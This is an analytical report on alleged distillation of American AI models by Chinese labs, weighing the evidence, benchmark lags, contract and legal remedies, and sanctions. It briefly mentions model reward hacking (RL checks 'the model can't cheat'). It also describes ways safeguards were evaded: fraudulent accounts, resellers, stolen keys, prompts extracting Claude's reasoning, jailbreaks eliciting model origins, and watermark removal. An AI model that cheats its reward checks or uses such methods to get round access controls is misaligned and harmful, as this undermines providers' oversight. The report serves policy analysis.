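A laboratory can break Anthropic's rules without distilling Claude, for example if its programmers use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, because they prefer it to anything they can legally buy. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that MiniMax used Claude Code for ordinary software development as well as for training data. Piyush Sharma, head of the security company Tuskira, told CyberScoop that with 28.8 million exchanges Alibaba's "goal was clearly replication". That volume makes casual use by a few employees implausible, but a company as large as Alibaba could also generate heavy traffic by giving its engineers a coding agent. The content of the requests is better evidence of distillation than their number. Anthropic says that Alibaba added a fixed instruction to its requests that made Claude write out its reasoning, and converted the results into data for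 supervised fine-tuning.

To show that a company trained on another model's output, an accuser needs evidence from the training process or the finished model. Anthropic says that Alibaba's transcripts went into Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. But Lebovic published security tests of Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 models on 24 April 2026, two days after the campaign described in Anthropic's letter began, so the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic later counted from May to July can't have shaped the versions he tested. Alibaba may have collected earlier exchanges that Anthropic left out of its figures, or used the later ones to train updates.

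Some evidence comes from people with no access to the accusers' logs. "Stolen Thoughts", a paper by eight researchers from seven institutions, suggests that Moonshot may have obtained hidden reasoning from American models and also implicates Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Joachim Schaeffer, one of the researchers, told The Stack's *Stolen valor* that it would be a big deal if any laboratory could train on the leading models' raw reasoning. The researchers have no obvious commercial stake in the dispute, and their finding fits Anthropic's account of both companies. It supports a suspicion about training but doesn't measure how much text either company used.

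The clearest public evidence of training on another company's model outputs concerns the Chinese military. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents and found that military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train systems intended for defence, according to TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems*. The review included research by the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, and Reuters says it verified the documents and found two dozen more military-linked cases. The researchers described the training themselves, but they weren't from the companies that Anthropic and OpenAI accuse, so we can't tell from the papers what Qwen or Kimi was trained on.

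### Errors in the US advisory

The NSA, CISA and FBI list twelve models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. They date R1 to early 2025 themselves, but most of the models on their list came out later:

| Model | Public release |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 |
| **DeepSeek V3** | **December 2024** |
| **DeepSeek R1** | **January 2025** |
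| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

The other two entries are "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", which are not the names of any OpenAI models. The agencies may mean GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, or the mini and nano versions of GPT-4.1, from April 2025. The list also conflicts with the agencies' dates for the campaign, because Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 all came out after mid-2025.

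The agencies may also have meant later versions of V3 and R1. That is plausible for V3, which DeepSeek kept updating until December 2025, but less so for R1, which it last updated in May 2025, before Grok 4, Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 existed.

The entry for MiniMax has a similar problem. The agencies list Gemini 3 Pro among the teachers for MiniMax's M2, but MiniMax released M2 in October 2025, before Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November. They also list GPT-oss-20b as a teacher for Moonshot, but OpenAI published that open-weight model under a licence that doesn't ban training competitors, so Moonshot didn't need permission to distil it.

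These mistakes undermine the claim that the listed models explain the original R1. Only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps GPT-4o mini were available in time, and none produces the long reasoning that R1 became known for. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, was available in late 2024 but isn't on the list. The mistakes also suggest that nobody checked the list against public release dates. That is a reason for caution about details outsiders can't check, such as the agencies' belief that the Chinese government probably knew of the campaigns.

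The mistakes do not show that DeepSeek did not use these models. The agencies may have good records of DeepSeek's requests to GPT-5 but have linked them to the wrong product. The mistakes also do not affect Anthropic's evidence, and its figures for DeepSeek in the September report come from 2026.

Accounts of Kimi K3's training also conflict. The agencies say that Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic, which would have the logs, says Moonshot's campaign targeted its Opus models. It mentions only one distillation case involving its stronger Fable or Mythos-class models, and the only attempt it describes is by Zhipu, which gave up on Fable. The agencies might have information from another source, such as a reseller or a cloud provider. Until one side explains the difference, the claim that Moonshot trained K3 on Fable data is weaker than the claim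 that it distilled Opus.

The agencies also call distillation "the critical core" of these companies' development, and infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But scale shows how much effort a company put into collecting text, not how much the text improved its models.

### What the accused say

DeepSeek has given the most specific public account of its data, though it did so before the 2026 accusations. It said that answers from OpenAI's models got into V3's pre-training data only by accident, but most of the accusations since February 2026 concern the kind of data developers use in post-training. Euronext reports that Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on Anthropic's June letter. Moonshot did not answer CyberScoop's questions in July before the article appeared, but a company's silence on the day of a news story is weak evidence either way.

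The Chinese government responded to the US advisory on 9 September. A commerce ministry spokesperson called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, the state-run Global Times reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). The spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard and of trying to suppress competition. The spokesperson said China would take countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to act against Chinese companies.

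The ministry is right that distillation is legitimate and common, and Anthropic agrees. Anthropic's complaint is about false accounts, stolen API keys and violations of its terms, so a general defence of distillation doesn't answer the accusations. The charge of a double standard would be stronger if American companies had used the same means of access and their government had ignored it.

### Developers outside China

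Every company that Anthropic and the US agencies have named is Chinese. This may partly reflect how they find distillers. An American developer can buy Claude under its own name, so it doesn't need the false accounts and resellers that help expose a Chinese campaign. Only the content and pattern of its requests would reveal that it was collecting data for a competing model.

Developers outside China have also trained on companies' models. The university researchers behind Alpaca did so openly in 2023. Lawfare reports that in February 2026 Google complained of an attempt to extract Gemini's abilities with 100,000 queries. Google did not name a culprit, and said that such attempts came from companies and researchers around the world.

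American laboratories have faced suspicion too. In March 2023, The Information reported that a Google researcher had objected to the use of ChatGPT conversations from the website ShareGPT in training Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. Google denied that it had trained Bard on them. In December 2023, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, refused a request, citing OpenAI's policies. An xAI engineer said the company had accidentally picked up some of the many ChatGPT answers on the web, and DeepSeek later gave a similar explanation for V3. The explanation is plausible in both cases, so the fact that a model sounds like ChatGPT, or even claims to be ChatGPT, is poor evidence that its developer deliberately distilled ChatGPT.

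## How much of the followers' progress comes from distillation?

Nobody has measured how much distillation contributes to the followers' progress. The evidence weakly suggests that distillation cuts the compute they need several-fold, and by more for narrow skills. That is probably not enough to make up for having a tenth of the leaders' compute. Followers have mostly stayed less than a year behind the leaders since 2023, but they could have done this by copying or by improving at a similar pace on their own.

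### The range of opinion

The NSA, CISA and FBI give distillation the largest role. In the September 2026 advisory, quoted by CyberScoop, they call it "the core—not merely a supplement" of six Chinese companies' development strategy. But a company whose strategy relies heavily on distilled data could still owe most of its progress to something else.

People with inside knowledge also disagree. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes a US official as saying Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In July, China's commerce ministry rejected the idea that Chinese companies had distilled American models at all,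 according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

Other observers fall in between. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, calls distillation essential to the rise of Chinese models but concludes that its role is "not decisive". In *America First*, mtslive argues that Moonshot certainly borrowed something from American models for Kimi K3, but that Chinese labs also pioneered techniques American labs now use. mtslive cites independent researcher Gavin Leech's rough breakdown of the causes behind K3, but admits not knowing how confident Leech is in it.

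### Epoch AI's estimate

Epoch AI made a more systematic attempt in April 2026. It considered three ways a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute might keep up: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the outputs of the leaders' models (distillation). Each closes the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. Epoch AI doubts that followers can out-invent companies that have more compute for experiments and pay researchers more. Copying methods helps the leaders too, because they also read the followers' papers. That leaves distillation as the most promising of the three.

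Epoch AI started with DeepSeek's distilled versions of R1, which needed several times less pre-training compute to reach their scores on GPQA and orders of magnitude less on MATH. DeepSeek trained these models on text R1 had written, not on R1's full output probabilities as Epoch AI assumed. The result is therefore more relevant to black-box distillation than Epoch AI thought, although the text included R1's complete reasoning traces.

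Because results on the two benchmarks differed so much, Epoch AI looked for models that had kept a broad range of abilities. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, and so with about a sixth of the training compute. Its developers used other improvements as well as distillation, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper bound on what distillation contributed.

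OpenAI's mini models are weaker evidence. They run so fast that they plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, and they do only slightly worse on many benchmarks. But OpenAI doesn't publish their sizes or say how many tokens it trained them on. A small model trained on far more text might take as much compute to train as the larger one.

Epoch AI tentatively infers from this evidence that distillation reduces the compute needed for a given level of ability several-fold. If the reduction is threefold, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute can do what would otherwise take three tenths. If it is sixfold, Olmo 3's upper bound, the follower can do what would otherwise take six tenths, and it would need a tenfold reduction to match the leader.

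Epoch AI attaches four caveats:

- Students keep less of the teacher's ability as they get smaller.
- Distilled models may do well only on the benchmarks their developers aimed at.
- Leaders can keep their strongest models for themselves or for selected customers.
- Reasoning across many kinds of tasks requires large-scale reinforcement learning, which followers must still run themselves.

The caveat about size matters least for the largest followers. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and estimates that competing American models are of similar size or smaller. The caveat about reinforcement learning matters more and is central to the arguments that distillation accounts for less of the followers' progress.

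### Does reinforcement learning do most of the work?

Lambert wrote in Interconnects in February 2026 that the benefit of distillation is real but "very jagged". A laboratory without a full training pipeline for some skill can make a big jump by distilling the model that is best at it. He estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens of data from Claude, compared with 20 billion in Olmo 3's dataset for supervised fine-tuning. He thought this much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. But he would not call distillation a crucial factor in the Chinese laboratories' post-training, and he doubted that anyone could easily measure its effect in months.

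Lambert considered DeepSeek's recorded use of Claude, 150,000 exchanges, negligible. At his estimate of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, that is 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens, which is not obviously negligible, since DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models with about 4 billion. A better reason to expect little effect is that DeepSeek already had a strong reasoning model, and some of the requests were for grading or for replies that avoid censorship. Lambert's judgment doesn't settle how much DeepSeek gained later, because Anthropic has since attributed about 80 times as many exchanges to DeepSeek in two weeks of July 2026.

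Some developers argue that followers would lose little without access to American models. In their view, imitation data mainly prepare a model for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which produces the large gains. RLVR uses the model's own attempts, so a follower can continue it after losing its teacher. To start without a teacher, the follower can have its own model attempt each task many times, fine-tune it on the best attempts, and repeat. This takes more compute than starting from a teacher's answers, but those answers don't solve the harder problems in RLVR: creating many varied tasks, designing checks that the model can't cheat, and building software that keeps the training data up to date as the model changes.

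Followers could also pay experts to write worked solutions. American laboratories buy these from companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor, and China has plenty of experts of its own. On this view, followers distil because it is cheaper and faster, and losing access to frontier models would raise their costs without stopping their progress.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero supports the argument, since it reached a high level in mathematics with reinforcement learning alone, but it was much weaker at programming and everyday requests. Training on a teacher's examples first can also make reinforcement learning much more efficient. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time succeeds at least once in only about 15% of groups of 16 attempts, the group size DeepSeek used. If a teacher's examples raise its success rate to 10%, that share rises to 81%. More than five times as many groups then contain a success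 to learn from at the start of training, so the examples could save a lot of compute even if reinforcement learning adds most of the skill. The saving would be greatest on long agent tasks, where first attempts often fail and each one takes a lot of compute.

### How far behind are the followers?

Epoch AI measures the gap with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks. The index gives each model a capability c, and each benchmark a difficulty d and a slope s, then chooses the values that best reproduce the known scores:

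$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s(c-d)}}$$

A model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. This makes it possible to compare models that took different tests.

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the frontier by an average of four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It measured the lag for each day by finding the last date on which the world's best model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average rises to six months if the open-weight model must have the higher score. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found an average lag of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. For Chinese models, Epoch AI found an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. The three-month open-weight average may be lower partly because it includes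 American models such as Meta's Llama, which led the open models for part of that time.

Others have measured individual models. Kimi K3 was released in July 2026, and scaling01 used both the ECI and an index from the company Artificial Analysis to estimate how much earlier the American frontier had reached the same level. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted how many days open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on nine public benchmarks with results on eight private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

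| Source | Followers | Period or date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models | Since 2023 | 7 months |
| scaling01, ECI | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01, Artificial Analysis | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
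| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo | 3 December 2026 | 177 days |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | Open-weight models | Undated | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | Open-weight models | Undated | 8 to 10 months |

The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. When K3 was released, agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and Chinese developers are strong at both. In late October, Artificial Analysis added harder tasks and more private tests. The Kimi model that had ranked fourth in the world on the old version fell to twelfth, according to *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?") (祁, 2026). It now scores 47, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. Epoch AI also warns that its own figures may understate the gap, because open-weight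 models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and leading laboratories don't always release their best models.

### Why a steady lag fits both explanations

A follower's lag behind the best models can't show whether it is copying them. Suppose the best models gain 15 ECI points a year. A follower that copies each one six months after its release is always six months, or 7.5 points, behind. A follower that uses no teacher, but starts 7.5 points behind and also gains 15 points a year, is always six months behind too.

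If a copier and an independent follower are both six months behind the frontier, a change in the frontier's speed will show which is which. Suppose the leaders go from gaining 15 points a year to gaining 30. A year later, the copier will still be six months behind, while the independent follower, still gaining 15, will be nine months behind. Real followers are harder to tell apart, because a new method or a better chip can speed up everyone at once.

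The steady lag could also be explained by compute instead of distillation. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that the gap in capabilities has changed little because the gap in compute has changed little. But Lambert, quoted in 4o4-ai's *My bets on open models mid 2026*, finds it surprising that the best closed models didn't pull further ahead, given how much more compute their developers have. Distillation could help explain why they didn't.

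The spread of ideas could also explain some of the followers' progress. Within seven months of Google DeepMind announcing its protein-folding system AlphaFold 2, a small academic team had built a system that came fairly close to its performance, with little public information about how AlphaFold 2 worked. Several laboratories produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, sometimes with much less compute. A follower that knows something works can avoid spending money on the alternatives, even if it has none of the leader's text.

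Followers get other kinds of help from the United States. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, list smuggled chips, reinforcement-learning tasks bought from vendors, espionage, returning researchers and the use of American models to speed up work. They single out distillation because it plausibly matters a lot and is relatively easy to fix. With these other kinds of help, a follower could depend heavily on American technology without depending mainly on distillation.

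The timing of the gap's narrowing is some evidence against distillation as the main cause. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), from the Washington think tank SCSP, shows the gap between the best American and Chinese models falling from roughly 26 ECI points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. It then grew to about 9 by November 2025. The US agencies date the distillation campaigns they describe from late 2024, so most of the narrowing came before them. However, earlier distillation may have gone unnoticed, and the gap might have grown faster without the later campaigns. SCSP also warns that benchmark data can't separate Chinese laboratories' own progress from what they gained by distillation.

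### Do followers improve after a teacher's release?

If a follower depends on a teacher, its abilities should improve soon after the teacher becomes available, mostly in the skills where the teacher is strong. MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within a day of its release, so one could test this by comparing MiniMax's models from before and after the switch, skill by skill. No such comparison appears to have been published.

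scaling01 tried a rougher test by looking for the point at which Chinese models began to improve unusually fast on the Artificial Analysis index. Since some time between August and October 2025, they have improved faster than American ones. That could be when large-scale distillation began, but scaling01 doesn't consider it a good estimate. Catching up is easier than leading, developers can train directly for the skills that the index measures, and the analysis looked at the two fastest-growing Chinese laboratories. The ECI shows no such catch-up.

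Release dates limit what K3 could have learned from the newest American models. Claude Fable 5 came out 37 days before K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol only 7 days before, and pre-training a model of K3's size takes much longer than that. Unless Moonshot had earlier access, Fable 5 could have influenced only the last weeks of K3's development. Post-training can be quick, so Fable 5 could still have made a difference, but it can't explain most of what K3 can do.

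### Can followers do what no teacher would show them?

American providers block many requests about cyberattacks, biological weapons and chemical weapons, so a distiller can't easily collect good answers on these subjects. According to scaling01, models that owe a lot to distillation should therefore be weaker on these subjects than one would expect from their other scores.

One result fits this prediction. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack in many steps. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 only matched Claude Opus 4.5 on these ranges, although it came close to Opus 4.8, a model about six months newer than Opus 4.5, on many coding benchmarks reported by Z.ai itself. But GLM 5.1 beat Opus 4.6 in Lebovic's private security tests, which is evidence against the prediction. A follower might also do badly on a cyber range because the tasks are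 long and unfamiliar. K3 scored below the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, even though providers don't withhold mathematics.

Moonshot's K3 beat every other model, including Fable 5, in WebDev Arena, where models build web pages, and it shared the lead with Fable 5 at writing fast low-level code for GPUs. A student model seldom overtakes a single teacher by imitation alone, so Moonshot probably added something, such as its own reinforcement learning or data from several teachers.

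### Traces of teachers in students

A student model's output can reveal what it trained on. Researchers led by a team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences used jailbreaks to get models to describe their origins. Qwen-Max's output identified it as Claude, and DeepSeek-V3's named OpenAI as its creator, Cheung reports. But such answers can also come from chatbot text on ordinary web pages, as with Grok, which once cited OpenAI's policies.

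Watermarks could be better evidence. A provider can make its model slightly favour certain words in a pattern that readers don't notice, and a student model trained on enough of the text may reproduce the pattern. Cheung cites US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said in July 2026 that the government had found watermarks from American models in many Chinese ones. Chinese military researchers have studied how to remove watermarks while keeping what the student learned, so the absence of a watermark doesn't rule out distillation.

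Another method compares the words and phrases that each model overuses and draws a family tree from the similarities. One such analysis suggests that DeepSeek switched from OpenAI's models to Gemini for training data. Epoch AI isn't sure how much weight to give this, and says it has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models trained on DeepSeek's data.

These methods can at best show that a student model was trained on a teacher's text. A model could show clear traces of that text and have gained almost nothing from it. A follower could measure the gain by training two versions of a model, one with the teacher's data and one without, but the accused companies have no reason to publish the result.

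### What happens when followers lose access?

Developers can test what is possible without a teacher model by training without one. Besides R1-Zero, the best-known example is Microsoft, which says it trained a recent model to reason from scratch, without traces from other models. Reasoning traces are now so common on the web that Microsoft may not have removed them all from its training data. Even if it did, the result would show only that a well-funded company can develop reasoning this way, and a follower might not be able to do it as quickly or as cheaply.

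A real loss of access would be a better test, and one may have begun in autumn 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their defences. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that Chinese models might lag by up to nine months. But Ahmed blames export controls and chips as well as the crackdown on distillation, and Washington announced further limits on chip sales the same month. 祁 suggests that leading laboratories' use of AI to improve their own AI may be a more important cause of the American lead. A wider gap this winter would fit all of these explanations.

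The followers also still have some teacher models. Moonshot reportedly turned to Google's and Meta's models when OpenAI and Anthropic cut off its access, and any follower can keep training on answers it has already saved. If followers keep pace under these conditions, that won't show they could do so without any teacher.

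## Can contracts, law or sanctions stop unauthorised distillation?

Contracts and lawsuits can deter an American company from distilling a competitor's model, because the company has assets and a reputation to lose. They can do little to stop a company in China that reaches the model through resellers or buys other people's transcripts. Sanctions could hurt that company, but mostly by restricting its access to chips, cloud computing and business partners, not its access to the model's outputs.

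### What the terms forbid

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all restrict training on their models' outputs, but their clauses differ. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) cover individuals, and a separate agreement (May 2025 version) covers businesses and API customers. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cover its API. Google's general terms (2026) cover all its services, and developers must also accept its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024).

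| Terms | What the customer may not do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, individuals | "Use Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI" |
| OpenAI, businesses and API | Use output to develop AI models "that compete with OpenAI's products and services" |
| Anthropic, businesses and API | "build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models" |
| Google, all services | Use AI-generated content "to develop machine learning models or related AI technology" |
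| Google, Gemini API | "develop models that compete with the Services" |

Most of these clauses depend on the word "compete", which is hard to define when the provider's own model can do almost anything. OpenAI's business agreement explicitly lets customers train models that sort or classify data, provided they keep those models in-house. It also lets them use outputs to fine-tune OpenAI's own models. Anthropic can approve exceptions. Google's general terms are the broadest because they don't mention competition, so a student who trained a spam filter on Gemini's answers would break them. The Gemini API terms are narrower, and they take precedence if the two conflict.

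None of the three companies claims to own the outputs. OpenAI and Anthropic assign whatever rights they have in them to the customer. The ban on distillation is therefore a promise about what the customer will do, not a property right that the provider could enforce against everyone. (Anthropic makes its assignment conditional on the customer obeying the terms, so a distiller may never have received it.)

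A provider that proves a breach may not recover much. Anthropic's terms exclude lost profits and limit damages to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If a follower bought 100 billion tokens from Claude Opus 5.5 for $2 million, the most it could owe for breaking the contract would be another $2 million, unless a court refused to apply the limit. OpenAI's agreement does allow claims for lost profits when a customer breaks the restrictions, and it lifts the overall limit for wilful misconduct. Both companies can also suspend the account and ask a court to order the customer to stop. They send most other disputes to private arbitration, so a provider could win or settle a distillation claim without any public ruling.

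### Whom the promise binds

A contract binds the people who agree to it. A laboratory that opens accounts under false names has agreed to the terms, but the provider has to prove who was behind the accounts. A laboratory that buys access through a reseller may not have accepted any terms. The reseller is in breach, since Anthropic forbids unapproved resale and OpenAI forbids trading in API keys, but it may be a shell company with too few assets to justify a lawsuit.

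Second-hand transcripts, like those that Anthropic says SenseTime bought from data vendors, are harder still to control by contract. The developer of the app that recorded them may have broken its contract, because Anthropic also forbids customers to support anyone else's attempt to train a competing model. But the laboratory that buys the transcripts has no contract with Anthropic. Hartford, a developer who makes open datasets, argues on his blog that OpenAI's restrictions don't bind third parties who receive the data, because the customer owns the output and can license it freely. That seems right under contract law. Anthropic could still accuse the laboratory of inducing the breach, but it would have to prove that the laboratory knew about the contract and encouraged the seller to break it.

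Providers could forbid customers to pass outputs on, but few customers would accept that, since many pay for a model to show its answers to other people. Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* contain such a ban but exempt many products on its main business platform, including Gemini 3 Flash. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) suggests that direct campaigns may be simple enough to stop but that purchases of other people's conversations remain hard to catch.

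### Copyright, trade secrets and computer misuse

Some legal claims don't require a contract, and copyright is the weakest of them. American law protects only works with a human author, and in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) a federal appeals court refused to let a computer scientist register an image he said an AI system had made on its own. A Beijing court recognised copyright in an AI-generated image in 2023, but gave the copyright to the user who wrote the prompts, not to the model's developer.

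The lack of copyright could also weaken the contract claim. In 2024, a federal judge in California dismissed a suit by X, formerly Twitter, against Bright Data, which scraped and sold public posts. X's users owned the posts, and the judge held that federal copyright law prevented X from using its terms to control who copied them. A distiller could make the same argument about text that belongs to the customer. Other courts have been more willing to enforce such terms, so the argument might fail.

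A trade secret is valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A closed model's weights clearly qualify, but a single answer sent to a paying customer doesn't. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) calls it a novel question whether millions of answers together would. One precedent that favours the providers is *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), in which a competitor had used a bot to take millions of insurance quotes from a public website. A federal appeals court held that taking so many could be misappropriation, even though anyone could look up one quote. But OpenAI and Anthropic have made such a claim harder to bring, because their contracts treat outputs as the customer's confidential information, not their own. They would have a stronger case over hidden reasoning traces, since providers withhold these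 and try to stop users from extracting them.

The main American law on computer misuse, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids access to a computer without authorisation. It probably doesn't cover a start-up that distils a model through its own paid account. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who was allowed to use a database had not broken the act by searching it for a forbidden purpose. A company that comes back after a ban is at greater legal risk. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held Power Ventures liable for continuing to use Facebook's computers after Facebook had told it to stop and blocked its IP addresses. According to Just Security, the act may fit the Chinese campaigns better than trade-secret law does, because they relied on fraudulent credentials.

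Using stolen payment cards or API keys is ordinary fraud. Lying to get access could be fraud too, even if the customer pays full price. Since *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), federal prosecutors don't have to show that the liar meant to cause the victim a financial loss. They would still have to convince a court that access to a model is property.

These precedents matter less if the defendant never comes to court. Anthropic announced no lawsuits when it accused three Chinese laboratories in February 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*). Prosecutors could charge people in China but could rarely arrest them. In May 2025, Benjamin Jensen of the think tank CSIS recommended that Congress make it a crime to intentionally distil a model in breach of its terms. Such a law would be hard to enforce abroad for the same reason, and at home it could turn an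 ordinary contract dispute into a criminal case.

### What the US government has done

Washington has therefore looked to national-security powers, which don't require a trial. Members of Congress introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on 15 April 2026, The Next Web reports, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it a week later. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) sets out what the bill would do:

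- Within 180 days, the government would identify the foreign companies that extract American models' capabilities and the networks that supply them with fraudulent accounts.
- It would publish a list of them, report to Congress and update the findings every year for three years.
- Officials would vote on whether to add each company to the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American technology.
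- The president could freeze the companies' assets and ban dealings with them, but would not have to.

Just Security defends the last point by arguing that a president who can withhold sanctions has something to bargain with. Sceptics note that the United States has long responded weakly to Chinese theft of intellectual property. After the committee's vote, the full House and the Senate must still pass the bill. Senators Bill Hagerty and Andy Kim have made their own sanctions proposal.

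In its memorandum of 23 April, the White House promised to share information about distillation campaigns with American AI companies, help the companies coordinate with each other, develop best practices with them, and "explore a range of measures" against those responsible. The memorandum imposed no penalties. *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), from the Washington think tank IAPS, argued that the memorandum also needed specific accountability mechanisms and a policy on the link between distillation and access to advanced chips. In June, President Trump signed another memorandum, which told the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to protect leading models from Chinese distillation, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. The joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI followed in September.

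Putting a company on the Entity List makes it harder for that company to buy American chips, but doesn't stop it from opening an account under a false name. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu, one of the accused companies, in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, yet Anthropic attributes 3.4 million exchanges in June and July 2026 to it. Companies can also avoid the chip restrictions through new subsidiaries, which some listed Chinese firms have set up within weeks. The Commerce Department wrote a rule extending the restrictions to any firm at least half owned by a listed company, then suspended it until November 2026 as part of a trade truce.

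For that reason, Just Security proposes escalating in stages. The government would first list DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which would also end the easier access to Nvidia's H200 chips that Chinese commercial buyers have had since January 2026. It would then forbid American cloud companies from renting them computing power for training, and sanction the resellers and individual researchers involved. If the laboratories still didn't stop, it would cut them off from the American financial system and threaten foreign cloud companies that kept serving them. Sanctioning resellers seems the most promising step, because several laboratories used the same resellers.

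Sanctions also have drawbacks for the country that imposes them. Cloud companies would have to screen their customers more closely, and American firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models might be dealing with a sanctioned company. China's commerce ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures in September 2026. Just Security considers limits on critical minerals the most serious possibility, since the United States has little capacity to process heavy rare earths. China could also restrict foreign access to its most advanced models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* cites a Reuters report that Chinese authorities have discussed doing so, though they have announced no final policy. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the American measures as a new round of technology controls, imposed in the name of distillation and motivated by unease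 about China's progress.

### Identity checks and shared records

Providers can act without waiting for Congress. Anthropic's terms require customers to help verify who they are and how they use the service, and both Anthropic and OpenAI limit access to countries they support. Providers can catch careless customers with these rules, but resellers replace banned accounts within hours.

A large campaign can also look like ordinary use. If each account sent six requests a day, roughly the rate of Moonshot's forwarded traffic, a follower could collect 10 million exchanges in 90 days with about 18,500 accounts. Anthropic found more accounts than that in a single reseller's network. Strict checks on every account would make such a network much more expensive but would also burden millions of legitimate customers.

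Sharing records would help providers more than checking each account separately. A reseller that loses its Claude accounts can move to Gemini, and Google will find it sooner if Anthropic has shared the payment cards, IP addresses and prompts it saw. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have shared some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that they were holding back because they weren't sure what antitrust law lets competitors share. According to Just Security, courts would probably accept narrow sharing of security data, but cautious company lawyers will slow it down until someone confirms that it is legal.

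In 2014, the two federal antitrust agencies stated that antitrust law shouldn't prevent companies from sharing information about cyberattacks, and Congress passed a law protecting such sharing the next year. Just Security's article comes from someone who works at the Law Reform Institute, which has asked the agencies for a similar statement on distillation. Even if companies shared everything they knew, that wouldn't reveal purchases of transcripts.

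### Objections to enforcement

Critics find it hypocritical for AI companies to complain about copying. The companies trained their own models on other people's writing, often without permission, and defend this as fair use. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, to settle a lawsuit over copies it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. When Anthropic made its accusations five months later, Elon Musk called it "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale".

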